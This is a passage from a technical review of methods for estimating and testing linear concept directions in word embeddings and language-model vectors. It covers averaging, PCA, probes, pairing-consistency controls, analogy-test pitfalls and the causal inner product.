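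LRCos made a larger difference for word2vec vectors, raising accuracy on derivation from 15.2% with the average to 45.6%. Drozd and colleagues conclude that a failed offset does not prove that the vectors lack the information. But LRCos has a different purpose from a concept direction. Its classifier learns to distinguish plural nouns from singular nouns and random words, without using information about which singular belongs to which plural. The researchers also tried training a classifier on the differences between paired vectors, without success.

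### The first principal component

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, called the first principal component. Researchers often apply it to the differences between paired vectors, using one of two versions that give very different results. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes the centred version, which first subtracts the average difference from every difference. The uncentred version skips this step.

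For the three invented pairs, centring turns the differences into (0, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Their first principal component is about (0.47, −0.88), which is 81 degrees away from the average direction, because centring removes what the pairs have in common and leaves only how they vary. Without centring, the first component is (0.79, 0.61), almost identical to the average direction of (0.8, 0.6).

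Henry explains the close match algebraically. If μ is the average difference, the uncentred version finds the main direction of

Cov(d) + μμᵀ

where Cov(d) describes how the differences vary around their average. When μ is large compared with that variation, the second term dominates and the component points along μ. When the pairs disagree strongly, the first term can pull it away.

Neither version determines the sign, because the line of greatest variation can point either way. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, projects both groups onto the component and reverses the component if the first group scores higher than the second. It also offers a variant that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its vectors, which leaves half the pair's difference and the negative of that half. This variant is equivalent to uncentred PCA of the differences.

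Experiments have given different results on how much the choice between averaging and PCA matters. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the methods on seven behaviours of a Llama chat model. In multiple-choice tests, the average difference was the most accurate on all seven. For refusal, it reached 90%, compared with 64% for PCA of the differences. Henry, however, found the two nearly equivalent across 17 concepts in six models. The average difference scored only 0.007 higher on AUROC, the chance that a random example of the concept scores higher than a random counterexample.

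Centring probably explains much of this conflict. Im and Li note that their component is undefined when all the differences are identical, which is true only of the centred version. Henry's comparison used the uncentred version. In Henry's results, the gap grew with the angle between the two directions and did not shrink with more pairs, so PCA remains biased when pairs vary a lot. The average is the safer choice for short, noisy word lists.

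Im and Li also prove that the average difference is the best single shift from the first group to the second, in the sense of the smallest average squared error. For any shift v,

average of ‖dᵢ − v‖² = ‖μ − v‖² + average of ‖dᵢ − μ‖²

The last term does not depend on v, so the error is smallest when v = μ. This result concerns moving whole vectors, and a researcher who wants only a direction could reasonably choose another criterion. Im and Li point out that it also guarantees nothing about individual pairs.

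### Trained classifiers

A linear probe trained to separate the two groups of words also yields a direction, given by its weights. Unlike the average, it can take account of how the words vary within each group. Linear discriminant analysis, which Braun used alongside logistic regression, shows the difference most clearly. Its direction is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the averages of the two groups and Σ is the covariance within them. This starts from the ordinary difference of averages and reduces its components in directions where words of the same group already differ widely.

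Word lists are usually too short for this correction. The longest of Park and colleagues' lists has only 126 words in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With so few points, a classifier can almost always separate the groups perfectly, and infinitely many directions do so. Perfect accuracy on the training words is therefore no evidence for any particular direction, and which one the classifier finds depends on the training method.

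On held-out texts, Henry found that logistic regression reached an average AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.965 for the average difference. Most of the advantage came from the minority of cases where the average difference scored below 0.95. Logistic regression scored 0.119 higher in those cases, which suggests that the model represented the concept linearly but the average difference missed it. *PoolBench* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern, with logistic regression matching or beating the average difference on easy concepts and doing worse on hard ones. In that paper, logistic regression was better on Gemma, about equal on Llama and worse on Mistral. Neither method seems to be better in general, and a classifier could score highly by relying on attributes correlated with the concept.

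In Im and Li's steering tests, the average also did better than the classifier on multiple-choice questions, but the classifier led on three of the seven behaviours in free-form answers. They observe that the two methods gave similar directions, but that the classifier's vector was much too short. This is a serious problem for steering, but it doesn't affect the estimate of a concept direction because researchers rescale the vector anyway.

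Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, applied both methods to Park and colleagues' word pairs, using the models' internal vectors. They warn that each method has its own bias. Subtraction cancels large components that both words of a pair share, while the standard penalty on large weights pushes a classifier towards directions in which the vectors vary widely. Their classifiers averaged more than 99% accuracy for two models, but for Gemma-2-9B they did no better than chance (50%) on 25 of the 27 concepts. They suspect the cause was uncentred vectors combined with the way Gemma scales them. Centring doesn't affect an average difference, because subtracting the same vector from every word's vector leaves the differences unchanged.

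### Outlying pairs and unequal lengths

The average also has a weakness, because longer differences influence it more. Suppose the invented list had a fourth pair, with a difference of (0, 20). This difference is about four times as long as the others and points in another direction, perhaps because one of the pair's words has a second meaning. The table shows how far each method's result then lies from the original direction of (0.8, 0.6).

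| Method | Influence of a long difference | Angle from the original direction |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | None, unless it is the chosen pair | 10° to 22°, or 53° for the outlier |
| Average difference | In proportion to its length | 31° |
| Average after rescaling each difference to length 1 | Same as any other | 12° |
| Uncentred PCA | In proportion to its squared length | 48° |
| Centred PCA | Greatest if far from the average | 67° (81° without the outlier) |

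The exact angles depend on the invented numbers, but one long difference generally distorts PCA more than it distorts the average, because PCA squares the lengths. A logistic classifier ignores the pairing, so it behaves differently. A word far on the correct side of the boundary barely affects it, but a word on the wrong side can shift it considerably.

Rescaling every difference before averaging limits the outlier's influence, but the result is no longer a difference of two group averages. The direction therefore depends on how the examples are paired, and a pairing error can distort it. Rescaling also amplifies very short differences, which may be mostly noise. How often extreme lengths occur depends on the data. In Braun's datasets of prompts, the lengths had a roughly bell-shaped distribution and a small spread relative to their average, so rescaling would probably have changed the direction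 little.

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) describes several other averages that resist outliers. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the vectors. For the four invented differences, it is (3.5, 4.25), about 14 degrees from the original direction. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values in each dimension and averages the rest. Another method divides the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages in each dimension. All of these methods need enough typical pairs to outweigh the unusual ones. With the four pairs for pronoun⇒possessive, even the lightest trimming would discard half the values in every dimension.

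## Testing whether the pairs of one concept share a direction

Any list of word pairs has an average difference, even if the pairs have nothing in common, so computing a concept direction doesn't show that the pairs share one. Researchers also have to measure how closely the differences agree and compare that with the agreement among other pairs. The choice of comparison matters because a concept's pairs can agree far better than random pairs but hardly better than the same words paired in the wrong order.

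### The leave-one-out projection

Park and colleagues tested their 27 concepts one pair at a time. They set a pair aside, estimated the concept direction from all the others, and measured how far the difference of the missing pair extends along that direction:

pᵢ = ⟨γ̄₍₋ᵢ₎, γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))⟩

Here γ̄₍₋ᵢ₎ is the direction estimated without pair i. The angle brackets stand for the causal inner product, which works like a dot product after rescaling the space so that the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in every direction. A positive pᵢ means pair i points broadly the same way as the rest. If the pairs share no direction, the projections should scatter around zero.

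Leaving the tested pair out of the average is essential because including it raises its cosine with that average. If n differences have equal length and are all perpendicular to one another, they have no direction in common, but each still has a cosine of 1/√n with their average, which is 0.50 for four pairs, 0.30 for 11 and 0.13 for 63. Short lists would therefore look more consistent than long ones even when the pairs in both share no direction. Without the tested pair, the cosine is zero for a list of any length. In the invented example of *king*–*queen*, *man*–*woman* and *actor*–*actress*, the cosines fall from 0.98, 0.97 and 0.93 to 0.97, 0.92 and 0.82 when the direction comes from the other two pairs.

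Park and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For comparison, they projected the differences between the words in 100,000 random pairs onto each concept's direction. A random pair is equally likely to come up in either order, so these projections centre on zero. If the words are drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the projections' standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4, for every concept, because the rescaled vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction and subtracting one independent draw from another doubles the variance.

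For 26 of the 27 concepts, the projections of the real pairs lay clearly to the right of the random ones. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as *bus* and *seats*. Park and colleagues call it the sole exception in the main text, but write in an appendix that "some concepts, such as" thing⇒part lack a direction, so there may be borderline cases. They judged the results from histograms and set no numerical threshold. Some of the histograms contain very few pairs. Pronoun⇒possessive has only four, each tested against a direction computed from the other three.

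The thing⇒part concept more likely failed because the relation is loose than because it has too few pairs. It has 13, more than several concepts that passed. A seat is furniture and an engine is machinery, and an engine is also a whole with parts of its own, so neither side of the list forms a natural class of words. Static embeddings gave the same result. When Gladkova and colleagues tested vectors built from word counts on BATS, accuracy for parts and wholes was 3% or 4% at every context window setting they tried.

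### Why random pairs are a weak baseline

The words in a random pair usually differ in part of speech, topic and frequency all at once, and in a different way for each pair. Almost any list of pairs with some regularity will have differences that align more closely. In thing⇒colour, for example, the second word is always a colour. If colour words lie close together in the vector space, all 21 differences will point partly the same way, whether or not *ant* is paired with *black*. This may be why thing⇒colour passed the test and thing⇒part failed it, although both connect an object with something true of it.

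The average projection is almost useless for telling a real relation from two clusters of words. Re-pairing the words of a list doesn't change the average difference, so it doesn't change the average projection onto a fixed direction either. In the invented example, the correct pairs have projections of 4.4, 5.2 and 5.4 onto the direction (0.8, 0.6). If *king* is paired with *woman*, *man* with *actress* and *actor* with *queen*, the projections are 1.2, 9.2 and 4.6. Both sets average 5, but the projections of the incorrect pairs are more spread out.

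Leaving out the tested pair makes the average depend on how the words are paired, but only slightly when the list is long. If each of 63 differences has a cosine of 0.3 with the true direction, and shuffling doubles their squared length because mismatched words lie further apart, the average leave-one-out projection falls by only about 18%. A list with every word matched to the wrong partner could still have much higher projections than 100,000 random pairs.

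### Keeping the words and shuffling the pairs

A stricter control keeps the same words on each side of the pairs and changes only which word is paired with which. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) based two scores on this control in *Analogies minus analogy test*. Park and colleagues cite that paper as a reason for averaging the differences, but they compared their own pairs only with random pairs.

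The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the differences of two pairs from the same list:

OCS = average of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all i ≠ j

The OCS is 1 if all the differences are parallel and 0 if they are unrelated. If every difference has a cosine of c with a shared direction and the remainders are random, the OCS is about c². Differences between two tight clusters of words point in nearly the same direction however the words are paired, so a high score doesn't show that the pairing matters. If countries formed one cluster and capitals another, the differences for *France*–*London* and *China*–*Ottawa* would be nearly as parallel as those for the correct pairs.

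The pairing consistency score (PCS) measures whether correctly paired words have more parallel differences than shuffled pairs. Fournier and colleagues keep the first words in place, shuffle the second words so that no true pair remains, and recompute the cosines between the differences. They then estimate the probability that a cosine between two true differences is higher than a cosine between two shuffled ones, averaged over 50 shuffles. A PCS of 1 means that the true cosine is always higher, and 0.5 means that it is as likely to be lower as higher.

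The three cosines between the differences of the invented gender pairs are 1.00, 0.84 and 0.80, so the OCS is 0.88. Three pairs can be shuffled in only two ways that leave no pair correct, so the PCS can be worked out in full. The first shuffle gives cosines of 0.56, 0.08 and −0.78, all lower than every true cosine, for a score of 1. The second gives 0.88, 0.51 and 0.05, and the true cosine is higher in seven of the nine comparisons, for a score of 0.78. The PCS is the average of these two scores, 0.89.

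Fournier and colleagues computed both scores for the 40 relations in BATS, using word2vec vectors. They also built deliberately wrong lists, some with shuffled partners and some with random words on one or both sides. Every row below except the last shows the OCS.

| List | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopaedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
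| Same words, shuffled | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Random first words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Random second words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |
| Random words on both sides | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PCS of the true pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

Every list with at least one real column of words scored higher than fully random pairs, even when the pairing was arbitrary. For encyclopaedic relations such as capitals and colours, random first words scored slightly higher than the true ones (0.204 against 0.198), so most of the agreement among these pairs comes from the second words forming a cluster. Lists that joined the first words of one relation to the second words of another sometimes scored higher still (0.260 for encyclopaedic relations). Fournier and colleagues suggest that unrelated categories may lie further apart, which makes the differences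 between them more parallel.

For inflection, by contrast, shuffling cuts the concentration from 0.295 to 0.111, and the PCS is far above chance. *Student* and *students* differ almost only in number, so subtracting one from the other removes nearly everything else. If *student* is paired with *wives* instead, the difference includes everything that separates students from wives as well as the plural. A PCS above 0.5 suggests that subtraction is removing what the paired words share.

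The cosines are modest even for inflection. An OCS of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees between the differences of two typical pairs, and to a cosine c of about 0.54 between a typical difference and the shared direction. Differences from true pairs are reliably more parallel than those from shuffled pairs, but they are not close to parallel.

### What analogy completion measures

For several years the standard evidence for shared directions was the analogy test (*king* − *man* + *woman*). Fournier and colleagues show algebraically why it is a poor measure of shared directions. Let o be the step from *man* to *woman*. Setting aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the right answer is

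(king + o)·queen = king·queen + o·king + o·(queen − king)

The first term is the plain similarity of *king* and *queen*, the second does not involve the answer, and only the last compares the two steps. With word2vec vectors on BATS, the first term was large and positive, and the last was almost always smaller. A model can therefore return *queen* mainly because *queen* is close to *king*.

The same algebra explains why the usual answer is *king* itself when the program may return the words in the question. *Queen* beats *king* only if

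o·(queen − king) > king·king − king·queen

If all word vectors have length 1, the right-hand side is half the squared length of the step from *king* to *queen*. If the two steps are equally long, their length cancels, and the condition holds when the cosine between them exceeds 0.5. The average cosine for inflection was 0.295, so the test fails because the steps differ too much in direction, not because they are consistent but too short. Fournier and colleagues confirmed that the steps are about as long as the word vectors. When they allowed the input words as answers, word2vec's accuracy on inflection fell from 68.6% to 9.9%, and GloVe's from 64.5% to 22.4%.

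Excluding the input words rules out the correct answer to some questions. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, give the example "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what?" The correct answer is *white*, which the program cannot return because it is in the question. The same problem affects questions about colours, the languages of countries, and the young and shelters of animals.

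Linzen tested how much the step contributes by changing how it was used. Subtracting the step instead of adding it should fail, but for plurals it still gave the right word 45% of the time. He also reversed the questions, asking for *debug* from *debugging* instead of the other way round. Reversal flips both steps and leaves the angle between them the same, so accuracy should not change. It fell by 11 percentage points on average, with larger falls for well-known capitals (from 90% to 53%) and for American cities and their states (from 69% to 17%). A state such as Illinois has many cities, which could explain the fall for states, but a country has only one capital. Across categories, the changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with those of a method that ignored the step and returned the nearest neighbour.

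The step does contribute something, because in the same vectors the full method answered 60% of the questions correctly, 36 points more than the nearest neighbour alone. Linzen's results are a reason to subtract such a baseline from analogy scores, but they are consistent with a real regularity that is weaker than the raw scores suggest.

Rogers and colleagues found that the accuracy of GloVe vectors on BATS rose with the similarity between the starting word and the answer. In nearly 40% of the questions that GloVe got right, the answer was among the starting word's ten nearest neighbours, while in over 40% of the low-accuracy questions it was more than 90 places away. They suggest that this helps explain GloVe's low accuracy on derivation. *Happy* and *happiness* are different parts of speech and so appear alongside different words, which means their vectors are likely to lie further apart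 than those of *man* and *woman*.

Similarity isn't the whole explanation. Rogers and colleagues also looked for *remarry* starting from *marry*, taking the step for *re-* from ten different verbs. The starting word and the target stayed the same, so only differences between the steps could change the answer. Only *apply*–*reapply* led to *remarry*. Of the other nine pairs, *acquire*–*reacquire* gave *fiancée*, *tell*–*retell* gave *betrothed*, and several gave *marries* or *marrying*. The wrong words usually scored only slightly higher than *remarry*, so a step averaged over all ten verbs might have done better than most of them alone.

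### GloVe's scores on two tests

Lee and colleagues use GloVe to illustrate how much a claim of linearity depends on the test, citing a score of 75% on earlier analogies and one below 30% on BATS. Both numbers are correct, but they come from different sets of vectors. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, reported 75.0% on the Google set for vectors trained on 42 billion tokens, and 71.7% for vectors trained on 6 billion. Gladkova and colleagues obtained the 28.5% on BATS with vectors they trained themselves on about 5 billion tokens. Those vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set, so the drop for the same vectors is 52 points, slightly more than the survey's figures imply.

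Both tests used the same vectors, so the fall comes entirely from the questions. Similarity strongly affects the semantic questions. In a typical mistake that Gladkova and colleagues describe, their count-based vectors completed the analogy "cherry is to red as potato is to" with *potatoes* instead of a colour.

The fall is therefore ambiguous evidence about directions. Part of it may come from relations that have no consistent step, and part from answers too far from the starting word for the method to find. The pairing consistency score doesn't depend on finding a nearest word, so it is better at separating the two causes.

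### Which relations have consistent offsets

Fournier and colleagues computed the PCS for several kinds of vectors, including Numberbatch, which adds information from a knowledge graph to vectors learned from text. For BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, they used the fixed vector that each model stores for each token. A PCS of 0.5 is chance level for all of these vectors.

| Vectors | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopaedic | Lexicographic |
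|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| GloVe | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.623 | 0.550 |
| Numberbatch | 0.924 | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.552 |
| BERT tokens | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 tokens | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.513 | 0.508 |

Inflectional pairs have clearly consistent offsets in all five sets of vectors. The offsets of derivational pairs are less consistent, except in GPT-2, where they are more consistent than those of inflectional pairs. For encyclopaedic relations, consistency is only somewhat above chance in most of the vectors, and for lexicographic relations such as synonyms and parts, it is close to chance in all of them.

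The analogy test gives a different ranking. In this study, GloVe correctly answered 28.1% of the encyclopaedic questions but only 16.7% of those on derivation, although derivation has the more consistent offsets. Fournier and colleagues attribute the high encyclopaedic scores to clusters of words such as capitals. Numberbatch has the most regular inflection offsets, with the highest PCS, but anyone choosing vectors by analogy accuracy would have rejected it because it answered only 36.0% of the inflection questions, barely half of word2vec's score.

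The averages hide large differences within a type. The encyclopaedic group contains male–female pairs and capitals, but also animals and their shelters. Gladkova and colleagues' count-based vectors scored 79% on capitals and 0% on shelters. The group's average of 0.559 is therefore a poor guide to the score for gender, which could be much higher.

Nine of Park and colleagues' 27 concepts are inflections and six are derivations. For these 15, the shuffled control on older vectors gives some reason to expect that the shift in LLaMA-2 reflects how the words are paired as well as which words are in each group. The older results give reason to doubt this for thing⇒colour and country⇒capital. BATS has no translations or changes of capitalisation, so Fournier and colleagues' scores don't cover those concepts.

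GPT-2 is the closest of these to the models in later work, because it uses the same token vectors for input and output. Its OCS for inflection was only 0.097, about a third of word2vec's, so a regularity in static embeddings may not be as strong in a language model's unembedding vectors.

### Recent measurements on language models

More recent studies have used BATS to test larger models, mostly with other measures. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compares eleven models on the BATS analogies. Embeddings from OpenAI's ADA and Google's PaLM did better than the classical ones, but two older sentence-embedding models, SBERT and LASER, often ranked above all the open-source language models. The study excluded the input words from the answers, so its scores have the same weakness as those from 2013. The scores measure how well each model's vectors complete analogies, and only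 indirectly whether the offsets are parallel.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) tests GPT-J, an older open model, for a more flexible regularity than a shared direction. For each BATS relation, the researchers derived a matrix from the model's own computation and checked whether multiplying a word's internal vector by it produced the word's partner. In a second version, they also added a fixed vector. The matrix alone worked for many grammatical relations, while semantic and encyclopaedic relations mostly gained more from the added vector. This split between grammar and meaning fits the earlier results. But a matrix can move each word in a different direction, so its success does not imply that the differences between paired words are parallel.

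Whether pairs share a direction also seems to depend on how often their words occur together. Lee and colleagues' survey cites a 2025 study by Merullo and others that found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose words often appear together, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. If that holds more widely, a list of well-known pairs will tend to make a relation look more regular than it is across the vocabulary.

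Plain similarity is also a good predictor of the analogies that models write. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compares analogies completed by people and by language models. Parallel offsets predicted the models' answers better than the people's, but rules based on local similarity predicted both sets of answers better than parallel offsets did. People also tended to prefer completions whose offsets were more parallel. The study examined written answers, not the vectors of the models that wrote them, so it is better evidence about what makes an analogy good than about how a model represents a concept.

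The shuffled control needs only a word list and a model's unembedding vectors, so running it on the 27 concepts would take little compute. Its precision would depend on the number of pairs. The 63 pairs for noun⇒plural give 1,953 cosines between differences and the 11 for male⇒female give 55, but the four for pronoun⇒possessive give only six.

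## Testing whether two concepts are causally separable

If gender and language each have a direction, the angle between the two directions might indicate whether a model can change one concept without changing the other, because a step along one of two perpendicular directions has no component along the other. Park and colleagues compared their 27 concepts this way. However, a model's training does not determine the angles between its vectors, and in thousands of dimensions almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

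### Which concepts are separable

Gender and language are causally separable because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover every combination of their values. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not. The first concept has the values English and French, and the second has English and Russian. *King* has the value English for both, but each of the other three combinations would need a word that belongs to two languages at once.

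Separability in this sense depends on which words a language has, so it can be decided without a model. The vectors can only be used to test whether a model's directions for separable concepts are independent.

Taken strictly, the definition also rules out some pairs of concepts that seem unrelated. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish have no language in common, but none of their four combinations exists, because each would require a word that belongs to two languages, such as English and German. Male⇒female and verb⇒past form fail too, because English verbs have no feminine forms. Park and colleagues use the term more loosely, for concepts that "can be varied freely and in isolation". They compute the values for all 351 pairs of their 27 concepts and then judge whether the large ones make sense, without first sorting the pairs into separable and inseparable ones. This makes the comparison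 easier to pass than a test with predictions written down in advance.

### Why training leaves the angles open

A model's probabilities depend only on the dot products between context vectors and unembedding vectors. Multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the transpose of A's inverse, and the dot products stay the same:

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λ·γ

Suppose that in a two-dimensional model the step from male to female is (1, 0), the step from English to French is (0, 1), and the context vector is (2, 3). The log-odds are then 2 for the feminine word and 3 for the French one. Now let A add each word vector's second number to its first. The gender step is still (1, 0), but the language step becomes (1, 1), and the context vector becomes (2, 1) to compensate. The log-odds are still 2 and 3, so the two models make identical predictions, but the angle between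 the gender and language steps is 90 degrees in the first model and 45 degrees in the second.

Training scores a model only on its probabilities, so it does not favor one version of the model over another that gives the same probabilities. The ordinary cosine between two concept directions could therefore depend on which version training happened to produce.

### Deriving the causal inner product

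Park and colleagues get around this by choosing a measure of angles under which separable concepts are perpendicular. Any inner product can be written as

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. If M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues call the inner product causal if it is zero for the directions of every two separable concepts. In principle, a researcher could estimate thousands of concept directions and solve for M, but that would take far more concepts than anyone has good word lists for.

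They instead derive M from the vocabulary, assuming that if a token is picked uniformly at random, its scores on two separable concepts should be uncorrelated. For example, learning that the token is French tells you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. A token's score on concept W is λ̄_W·γ, where adding λ̄_W to the context vector changes W but no concept separable from it. The assumption covers only the vocabulary, and separable concepts may well be correlated in running text.

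Park and colleagues prove that under a causal inner product λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W, provided that enough separable concepts exist. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, the scores on W and Z are uncorrelated when

γ̄_Wᵀ M Σ M γ̄_Z = 0

Now take as many mutually separable concepts as the space has dimensions, and let their directions be the columns of a matrix G. Because the directions are perpendicular and have length 1 under M,

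GᵀMG = I, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

Because the scores are uncorrelated, GᵀMΣMG is a diagonal matrix. Call it D⁻¹. Putting the two together gives

Σ = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ

If D is the identity, then Σ = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, and the inner product is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Whitening the vectors with Σ^(−1/2) and then taking ordinary dot products gives the same values.

A four-word vocabulary illustrates the test. Let *king* be (0, 0), *queen* (2, 0), *roi* (2, 2) and *reine* (4, 2). The gender step from *king* to *queen* is (2, 0), the language step from *king* to *roi* is (2, 2), and their ordinary cosine is 0.71. The causal inner product uses the inverse of the vocabulary's covariance matrix. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the language step by the inverse gives (0, 2), whose dot product with the gender step is zero. The two concepts are therefore perpendicular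 under the causal inner product, because the vocabulary contains each combination of gender and language equally often.

Setting D to the identity is a convenience. M has d(d + 1)/2 free values, but perpendicularity imposes only d(d − 1)/2 conditions on them, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing the remaining d. Using the identity means assuming that the vocabulary varies equally along every concept in G, which is hard to believe for gender because most words aren't gendered.

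Taking D to be the identity does not affect the zeros, because GᵀΣ⁻¹G = D is diagonal whatever the values in D, so the concepts in G stay perpendicular under Σ⁻¹ even if the identity is wrong. The choice can change the cosine between directions that combine several of these concepts. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are three such concepts, the true cosine between g₁ + g₂ and g₁ + g₃ is 0.5, but Σ⁻¹ would give 0.8 if D had a 4 for the first concept and a 1 for the others. The fact that a value is non-zero is therefore more informative than its exact size.

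The derivation also needs a full set of mutually separable concepts, 4,096 of them for LLaMA-2, and nobody has shown that so many exist.

The causal inner product has a simple interpretation. With λ̄_W = Σ⁻¹γ̄_W, the covariance between the vocabulary's scores on two concepts is

γ̄_Wᵀ Σ⁻¹ Σ Σ⁻¹ γ̄_Z = γ̄_Wᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ̄_Z

which is the inner product itself. Each direction has length 1, so each set of scores has variance 1, and the value is also their correlation. A value of zero for gender and language means that tokens with high scores for "female" have no general tendency towards high or low scores for "French".

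As a sanity check, Park and colleagues plotted the scores of all 32,000 LLaMA-2 tokens on male⇒female against their scores on English⇒French and found no correlation. The scores on two verb concepts, verb⇒third person and verb⇒-*ing* form, were correlated. By the equation above, these plots display the same numbers as the comparison of directions, so they illustrate the result but are not independent evidence.

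### The 27-by-27 comparison

Park and colleagues computed the causal inner product for every pair of their 27 concepts and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap. On LLaMA-2, most values were close to zero. The larger ones formed blocks along the diagonal, because related concepts are next to each other in the list. The first ten concepts involve verbs, from *accept*–*accepts* to *agree*–*agreement*, and the last four are the language contrasts.

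Outside the blocks, the clearest overlap was between capitalisation and language. Lower⇒upper case had a noticeable inner product with English⇒French, French⇒German and German⇒Spanish, but not with French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, whereas German capitalises all nouns and English has its own conventions. The printed examples fit this explanation, since *ami*–*Freund* adds a capital letter, *April*–*avril* and *Arbeit*–*trabajo* remove one, and *année*–*año* leaves the case unchanged. Capitalisation and language pass the four-word test for separability because *king*, *King*, *roi* and *Roi* all exist, but their estimated directions are not always perpendicular.

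Ordinary cosines worked surprisingly well on LLaMA-2, where most of the separable concepts were nearly perpendicular even without the correction. Park and colleagues suggest that the starting values or some side effect of training may have left the vectors with roughly equal variance in every direction. There were two notable differences between the measures:

- Frequent⇒infrequent had high ordinary cosines with many concepts that seem unrelated to it, and the causal inner product made these much smaller.
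- English⇒French had low ordinary cosines with the other three language contrasts. Under the causal inner product it overlapped strongly with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, while remaining nearly perpendicular to German⇒Spanish.

On Google's Gemma-2B, the ordinary cosines did not follow meaning at all, but the causal inner product still did. Park and colleagues tentatively attribute this to Gemma's use of the same vectors for input and output, which may give the origin of its vector space a meaning. A shifted origin cannot fully explain the result, because subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels any shift they share. Sharing the vectors may have stretched the space along some directions. Acharya and colleagues report that in two later Gemma models the largest variance is about 160,000 times the smallest, compared with 14,000 to 25,000 times in two small Llama models. Such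 stretching can let a few directions dominate every ordinary cosine.

The comparison is presented as a picture, with no threshold for which values count as large, so it helps to know what chance would produce. Random directions in LLaMA-2 have a typical cosine of 1/√d, or 0.016, so about one of 351 independent comparisons would exceed 0.047 in absolute value. Anything well above that needs an explanation other than chance. Values near zero are harder to interpret, because errors from short word lists also pull cosines towards zero.

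### When two lists share words

Some of the overlap within the blocks may come from the word lists and have nothing to do with concepts. Let a, b and c be three unrelated words whose vectors are perpendicular and have the same length L. The differences b − a and c − a then have the dot product

(b − a)·(c − a) = b·c − a·b − a·c + a·a = L²

If the vectors for three unrelated words a, b and c are orthogonal and have length L, the differences b − a and c − a each have length √2 L. Their cosine is L²/(2L²) = 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, because both differences start from a. The cosine is also 0.5 if both differences end at the same word. If one ends where the other begins, as in b − a and c − b, the cosine is −0.5, which looks the same as 0.5 in a heatmap of absolute values.

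Whitening does not remove this effect and can create it. If *reine* is missing from the four-word vocabulary above, the steps *king*–*queen* and *king*–*roi* have a cosine of exactly 0.5 under the causal inner product, instead of zero. In two dimensions, any three words not on a line would give the same result, whatever their meanings.

The published lists do share words. Park and colleagues print only one example pair per concept, and even these 27 pairs overlap repeatedly:

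| Word | Concepts whose example pair contains it |
|---|---|
| *accept* | verb⇒third person, verb⇒past form, verb⇒verb + -*able* |
| *adding* | verb⇒-*ing* form, -*ing* form⇒third person, -*ing* form⇒past form |
| *adds* | -*ing* form⇒third person, third person⇒past form |
| *added* | -*ing* form⇒past form, third person⇒past form |
| *bad* | adjective⇒comparative, adjective⇒superlative, frequent⇒infrequent |

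Nearly all of these concepts belong to the verb block or the neighbouring adjectives. The examples for the four language contrasts share no words, but one pair from each list is too little to show that the full lists don't overlap. French⇒German and French⇒Spanish have 35 pairs each, and GPT-4 could easily have used some of the same common French words for both.

How much this matters depends on how well the pairs agree. Suppose, as in the simple model used earlier for the number of pairs, that every difference has length 1 and a cosine of c with its concept's true direction. Let two concepts have perpendicular true directions and lists of n pairs that start from the same n words. If the remainders of two pairs with the same first word have a cosine of 0.5 and all other remainders are unrelated, the estimated directions have a cosine of

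½(1 − c²)/n ÷ [c² + (1 − c²)/n]

although the true cosine is zero. For two lists as long as those for adjective⇒superlative or verb⇒-*ing* form, this gives:

| Pairs in each list | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 9 (adjective⇒superlative) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 31 (verb⇒-*ing* form) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

When the pairs have a direction in common, the effect of shared words shrinks as the lists grow, because averaging cancels what is specific to individual words and keeps the common direction. Without a common direction, averaging doesn't help and the cosine stays at 0.5. Static embeddings had a c of about 0.54 for inflection. At that level, shared words could account for only a small part of any strong overlap among the verb concepts, though they could account for much more if the lists were short.

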